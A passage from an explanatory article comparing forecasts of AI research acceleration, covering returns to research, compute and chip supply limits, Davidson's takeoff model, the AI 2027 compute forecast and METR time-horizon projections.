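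That growth rate is a weighted average of four estimates that differ widely. The one with the most weight, 1.17 a year, comes from the falling prices of open models on a test of graduate-level science. The lowest, 0.09 a year, comes from the part of Gundlach and colleagues' gains that did not depend on scale. The answer therefore depends on which estimates are used. Leaving out the lowest would raise the efficiency return to about 1.26, while relying on it alone would reduce the return to 0.1.

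If the return were only slightly above 1, progress would also speed up very slowly at first. At a return of 1.07, each doubling of total research takes about 5% less time than the one before. After ten such doublings, AI would be more than a thousand times as efficient, but the percentage growth rate would be only 1.6 times its starting value. The return would have to be closer to 2 for progress to become dramatically faster within a few doublings.

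The model leaves out the compute used for experiments and training, so it can't answer the main objection. Tadepalli acknowledges this and describes the model as a theory of how AI can replace human research labour. If chips for experiments run short, an explosion would be less likely than the simulations suggest. The model also leaves out some reasons to expect faster progress, including the complete automation of research and AI with much better judgement than people about which research to pursue.

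### Is AI speeding up research enough?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to measure each bottleneck separately. They ask how much more research a company gets done when its AI becomes slightly more capable, whatever the reason. Progress accelerates by itself if

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{extra research per ECI point} \times 6.5 > 1$$

The 6.5 is the slope that relates compute to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and using it here assumes that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more compute. The calculation uses a return to research of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. The threshold is then 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15%. If the one-point step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive, the company would meet the condition.

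To estimate the actual figure, they use the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. When Sonnet came out in early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points works out at

$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%$$

per point, which is below the threshold. To reach 15% per point, the increase would have had to be about ninefold.

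The 9% figure is probably too high as an average for the period. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and making staff four times as productive doesn't produce four times as much research if they have to wait for experiments. But an average doesn't show the trend. Cunningham and colleagues think each point now adds more than it used to, because early models were almost useless for research, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

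The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of that growth from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table applies their formula to each of these rates, with research inputs still growing threefold.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | Extra research needed per ECI point |
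|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | main stage of training, small scale | 42% |
| 2.5 times | main stage of training, largest scale | 18% |
| 3 times | main stage of training, 2012 to 2023 | 15% |
| 10 times | whole process of developing a model | 7% |

With the last estimate, 9% would be enough. That estimate may include gains from better training data and reinforcement learning. These gains have mattered more since 2023, but a company may not be able to repeat them without more compute or human help. Research inputs have probably also grown faster than threefold since companies began to use coding agents heavily, which would raise the threshold again.

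The condition applies to a company whose hardware stays the same. In practice, better AI also brings in revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second feedback loop adds to the software loop, so progress could accelerate even if software alone falls short of the threshold. But in that case, the rate at which the company could obtain chips would limit the pace of progress.

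## How do forecasts of rapid AI progress treat hardware?

Anyone forecasting rapid AI progress has to make an assumption about the supply of chips. Some forecasters assume that it grows with investment. Others hold it fixed to see what software could do alone, or assume that progress depends almost entirely on chip supply. Much of the disagreement between their results comes from this choice.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

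Tom Davidson built an early formal model of the question while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of it. He called this period the takeoff. He guessed that training the second system would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first, although he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible.

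The model multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software efficiency} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent on the largest training run}$$

Davidson first worked out how fast effective compute would grow without any help from AI. He expected the world's spending on AI chips to double every three years, because chip factories take so long to build. The computation that a dollar buys would also double about every three years at first, and software efficiency every 2.2 years. He expected the share of the world's chips that a developer could use for one training run to rise two- to threefold a year until it reached a limit. Together, these trends would increase effective compute about fivefold a year at first, and 2.5-fold a year once the share stopped rising. At an average of about threefold a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years.

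Automation shortens this. If AI takes over half of the tasks in chip design, engineers can concentrate on the other half, which doubles the work they get done. The AI systems may also do far more of their half than people did. That helps too, but only up to a point, because the human tasks become the bottleneck. With a share *x* of tasks automated, Davidson's best guess is that output rises by a factor of between

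$$\frac{1}{1-x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{(1-x)^3}$$

which is two to eight times for half the tasks. Extra spending multiplies this gain. If companies double their research budgets and AI doubles what each dollar achieves, research effort quadruples. Automation also makes the whole economy grow faster, so there is more money for chips.

A more detailed version of the model includes further bottlenecks, which lengthen the takeoff to about 12 years without automation. Automation cuts it to about five. When Davidson ran the model many times with different inputs, the median takeoff was 2.9 years, and 80% of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

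The fastest results, takeoffs of less than a year, depended heavily on using a larger share of the world's existing chips, as Davidson explained in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about a draft of the report. That share can still grow. All 12 million H100e sold by mid-2025, running for three months at 40% utilisation, could have performed almost 4 × 10^28 operations, about 75 times as many as Grok 4's training took. But the largest runs have been growing fivefold a year and the stock of chips 2.6-fold, so the share roughly doubles every year. At that pace, the largest run would use every chip in the world in only about six years.

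Davidson's hardware inputs have turned out too low. His trends for spending and computation per dollar together imply that sales of compute grow about 1.6-fold a year, but they have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. His median date for AI that can do all cognitive work was 2043. With newer data on compute and algorithms, his model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

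The weakest input is the amount of compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive work. Davidson's best guess was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and 10^32 for AI that can do a fifth of that work. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since then, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or about 1/800 of the lower estimate. Either AI in 2025 was a long way from automating a fifth of cognitive work, or the guess was too high. Lowering the requirement from 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP raised Davidson's estimated chance of a takeoff in under a year from about 25% to 40%.

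### Software progress with no new hardware

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden exclude hardware growth by holding an AI company's chips fixed from the moment it can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This replacement multiplies research labour by 900. They conclude that software alone would probably produce more than three years of AI progress in one year.

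| Progress at the recent pace | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| at least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| at least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute. Software alone would therefore have to make six years' worth of its usual progress to deliver three years of overall progress, which is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

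The result depends first on how much the 900-fold increase in labour speeds up software research at the outset. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. After that, the pace depends on *r*, the return to research. As in Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating if the return is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Each time software doubles, the time needed for the next doubling changes by a factor of

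$$2^{\,p\,(1/r - 1)}$$

where *p* is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate more of each other's work.

The table applies this formula to ten doublings, with *p* set to 0.3 for illustration. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently been doubling every three months, so ten doublings at that pace would take two and a half years.

| Return to research | Initial speed-up of 2 | Initial speed-up of 8 | Initial speed-up of 32 |
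|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7 years | 22 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 13 months | 3 months | 3 to 4 weeks |
| 3.6 | 8 months | 2 months | 2 weeks |

With the lowest values of both, progress soon becomes slower than it was before automation. The table omits the limit on software efficiency, which Davidson and Houlden put between a million and 10^16 times the starting level. In their model, the return to research falls steadily as software approaches this limit.

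The initial speed-up nearly determines the headline figures. Suppose software research becomes *f* times as fast and stays at that pace. In one year it makes *f* years' worth of software progress, or *f*/2 years of overall progress, so *f* must be above 6 to fit more than three years of overall progress into one year, and above 20 to fit more than ten. Davidson and Houlden treat every doubling of *f* between 2 and 32 as equally likely, which gives a 60% chance that *f* is above 6 and a 17% chance that it is above 20. These probabilities almost exactly match their results. The match is partly luck, but it means that the later acceleration and the eventual limit roughly cancel out across their simulations.

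Davidson and Houlden's evidence for the initial speed-up is mostly guesswork by researchers. Answers from five researchers they cite imply that software progress would be about 10 times as fast, or 28 times as fast when the researchers estimated each source of the gain separately. Others thought they would work 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which implies a speed-up of about 21 times. None of these researchers has had 900 times as much help with no extra chips. If AI research resembled American manufacturing, research effort could rise less than sixfold on fixed hardware, as calculated earlier, and three years of progress in one year would not quite be possible. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, which implies no such ceiling.

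These forecasts describe their assumption of a fixed chip supply as conservative, since a real company would keep adding hardware. Their starting point is less conservative, because it assumes that research is already fully automated and doesn't pause for people to check the results.

### The compute behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain hands its research over to AI during 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated the hardware that such a company would have.

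Dean expected the world's AI compute to grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. Better chips would account for 1.35-fold annual growth and higher production for 1.65-fold. The leading company's share would also quadruple, so its compute would grow 40-fold. By the end of 2027, each of the largest two or three developers would have 15 million to 20 million H100e.

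OpenBrain needs only about 6% of this compute to run a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed. That is roughly one H100e per copy, mostly on specialised inference chips. Dean allocates almost six times as much to the experiments these copies run, and another 20% to generating training data. The split reflects the objection that AI researchers will be short of chips for experiments.

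The world total is slightly ahead of this forecast. Dean expected 18 million H100e at the end of 2025 and 40 million at the end of 2026. Epoch AI counted about 20 million at the end of 2025, and the total had reached roughly 40 million by September 2026. OpenAI's share is also close to the forecast. It grew from about 5% at the end of 2024, by Dean's estimate, to between 8 and 9% a year later, when Dean's growth rate implies 7.5%. xAI fell well short of the 1.3 million H100e that Dean expected it to add in 2025, and was using only about half that number at the end of the year. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million.

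Dean correctly identified packaging and memory as the main limits on chip production, but thought advanced wafers would not limit it until after 2027, when in fact they were already scarce in 2026. Once wafers became the limit, he expected growth in chip production to slow from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. With chips still improving 1.35-fold a year, the total computing power produced would then grow only about 1.7-fold a year.

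*AI 2027* forecasts hardware growth in detail, but its fastest phase of AI progress doesn't depend on that growth. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the scenario's forecast of how AI would improve after it took over coding included no increase in compute. With the forecast's median inputs, each doubling of the speed of research took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes three months, all the later ones together take only seven more months, until software reaches its limits.

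### How the authors revised their forecast

The group's successor model, from December 2025, gives hardware a larger role. With the median inputs of Eli Lifland, one of the authors, the earlier model predicted that AI would become able to fully replace a company's programmers in January 2027. The new model predicted December 2031. The five-year difference comes from several changes.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
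|---|---|
| AI helps research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute | 1 year |
| Other updated inputs | 1 year |

Hardware accounts for up to two of the five years. The first row shows a two-year delay because the new model allows for diminishing returns to research and assumes that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding.

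The new model also changes what happens after AI takes over coding. A company short of chips for experiments gains little from writing code even faster. It can gain more from research taste (skill in choosing experiments and learning from them), which gets more out of the same chips. In the median case, taste doesn't improve enough to keep progress accelerating, and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling took three months, ten doublings would take six and a half years with no other improvements. However, doublings got faster in 38% of simulations.

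Because compute keeps growing in the new model, research can continue even if the software loop stalls. The new model therefore gives lower probabilities than the old one to both very fast and very slow takeoffs. Mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs chips or builds factories, Lifland raised the chance of superintelligence within three years of automated coding from the model's 43% to 60%. He raised the one-year chance less, from 26% to 30%, because changes to hardware take longer.

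The forecast dates moved closer again in 2026. The forecasts are now for an "automated coder", AI that writes code well enough that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for that work. According to *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), the median estimate of Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In the next quarterly update, the AI Futures Project calculated that progress had run at 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

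That update also made the model simulate the leading company's training runs. An AI might find a better training method in a day, but the company benefits fully only after using that method to train a new model. Including this delay made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower. The model still used compute growth figures from December 2025, and one author had since come to expect more investment in data centres, so it may underestimate compute growth.

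The update includes a simpler forecast that does not explicitly model hardware. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at leading companies twice as productive, a gain of 100%. If this gain doubles every five months, programmers will be 20 times as productive after about 21 months, which he takes as the level of an automated coder. The trend comes from years in which compute was growing very fast. If that growth slowed, the simple forecast would be too early, whereas the full model would account for the slowdown.

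Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about the speed of progress even when they assume identical hardware. Kokotajlo expected research taste to improve considerably faster. Replacing his estimate with Lifland's lengthened the time from automated coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years, according to the AI Futures Project's comparison of their inputs. In the group's newer scenario, *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments act to delay it.

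### What happens if compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tie progress much more tightly to hardware in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and that researchers improve algorithms only by running experiments. Extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference, so a software intelligence explosion is impossible by assumption.

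Slower growth in compute then has two effects. Training runs grow more slowly, and so does the number of experiments, which eventually slows the improvement of algorithms in the same proportion. The result is a simple rule:

$$\text{future horizon growth} = \text{future compute growth} \times \frac{\text{past horizon growth}}{\text{past compute growth}}$$

These are all exponential growth rates. If a developer's compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, its growth rate would halve, and a horizon that doubles every 131 days would instead double every 262 days.

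Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under those projections, the company's compute would keep growing at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slow. The slowdown would delay the point at which AI completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

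The slowdown delays more demanding milestones for longer, because more of the progress towards them has to happen after it begins. It hardly affects milestones that AI reaches before 2028. Someone who expects automated research by 2028 could therefore accept the entire compute forecast and still predict an intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, because models in a family use nearly the same algorithms with different amounts of compute. Ten times as much training compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long. This relation was roughly steady across four orders of magnitude, though it seemed to flatten slightly for the largest models. If the flattening is real, week-long tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two. But the evidence comes from only two families, and the researchers partly inferred the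 horizons from other benchmarks.

The assumption that extra labour is useless makes little difference if the labour is human. With human researchers included, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of the horizon by 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could make a much bigger difference because their number could grow far faster than a company's staff. In its original paper on the trend, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on compute to slow the horizon's growth somewhat, but also expected substantial automation of AI research once the horizon reached tens of hours.

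Recent data fit the rule poorly. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days when measured from 2023. If the rule held, compute growth would also have sped up by about 60%. Kokotajlo favours the explanation that in 2024 companies began to greatly increase the compute they used for reinforcement learning. They can't keep increasing it at the same rate once reinforcement learning makes up most of a training run, so the trend may slow again.

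### When revenue buys more chips

Cunningham and colleagues point out that revenue from better AI can pay for training data as well as chips. This economic loop could therefore relieve the shortages that would otherwise stop a software explosion.

In this loop, revenue appears to grow fast enough to pay for more compute. The AI Futures Project found that the leading developer's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the slope given earlier, ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points, so a developer could expect it to bring about ten times the revenue, even without better algorithms. The relation is rough, since revenue also depends on how much compute a company uses to serve customers and on its profit margin. But Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, and its spending on compute only fourfold.

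Hardware takes much longer to improve than software. Suppose a new model doubles a developer's revenue in January. If factories are already making the chips the developer wants, these might arrive in July, and a three-month training run on them would finish in October, so the whole process takes at least nine months. If the developer has to pay for an upgrade to a chip factory, the first extra chips will appear about two years later, and installing them and training a model will take another six months, for a total of about two and a half years. Better software can reach the company's existing chips within days, or within about three months if it requires a new training run.

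A developer can get chips sooner by outbidding other customers, but the industry as a whole cannot. If all developers had ten times as much to spend while the supply of new compute rose 2.5-fold, they could pay four times as much per unit, and much of the money would go to chip owners and manufacturers.

This is why hardware supply limits the speed of the economic loop even when money is plentiful. Davidson allowed for the delay by assuming that the world's spending on AI chips would double only every three years. The industry has grown faster than that, partly by taking over production lines used for phones and other products. Cunningham and colleagues add that electricity, capital or the growth of the wider economy may restrict compute later. Davidson's model caps the cost of the largest training run at 1% of world output, about $1 trillion.

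### What forecasters expect

People who don't build such models give lower probabilities of a sharp acceleration. In an August 2025 survey by METR, AI experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 8%.

These answers may be consistent with the 60% from Davidson and Houlden, who assume that AI has already fully automated research. If 60% is right and a threefold acceleration requires full automation, the experts' answer implies about a one-in-three chance of full automation in time, and the superforecasters' answer implies about one in eight. Respondents might also have expected companies to keep buying chips, which makes an acceleration easier.

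Survey results on this subject vary with the wording. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for AI that surpasses people was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. By December 2025, combined forecasts from the prediction platforms Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. In the newest forecasts, the AI Futures Project's 2026 update, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which one of the three authors lowered to 60% to allow for what the model leaves out. These forecasts come from a small group and assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows and that governments don't slow them down.

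### How to tell which forecast is wrong

The forecasts measure different things, so their dates and speeds are not directly comparable. Each would look wrong after different observations.

| Forecast | What happens to compute | Predicted speed | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Spending on chips doubles every 3 years; the largest run uses a growing share; AI helps to improve hardware | Median of 2.9 years from automating 20% of cognitive work to 100% | Effective compute grows 10,000-fold after the 20% mark and AI still can't do much of the rest |
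| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Fixed | About 60% chance of 3 years' progress in one | Full automation makes software research only two or three times as fast |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | World total grows 2.25-fold a year, leading company 3.4-fold; none added during the software explosion | A million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027 | No automated coder by the end of 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 and 2026 | Grows more slowly than before; experiments and training runs limit software progress | Automated coder probably before 2030; superintelligence one to two years later on the authors' median inputs | AI does all the coding, but research hardly speeds up |
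| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | OpenAI's growth slows from about 2028 | Month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 | Compute growth slows and the time horizon keeps doubling as fast as before |
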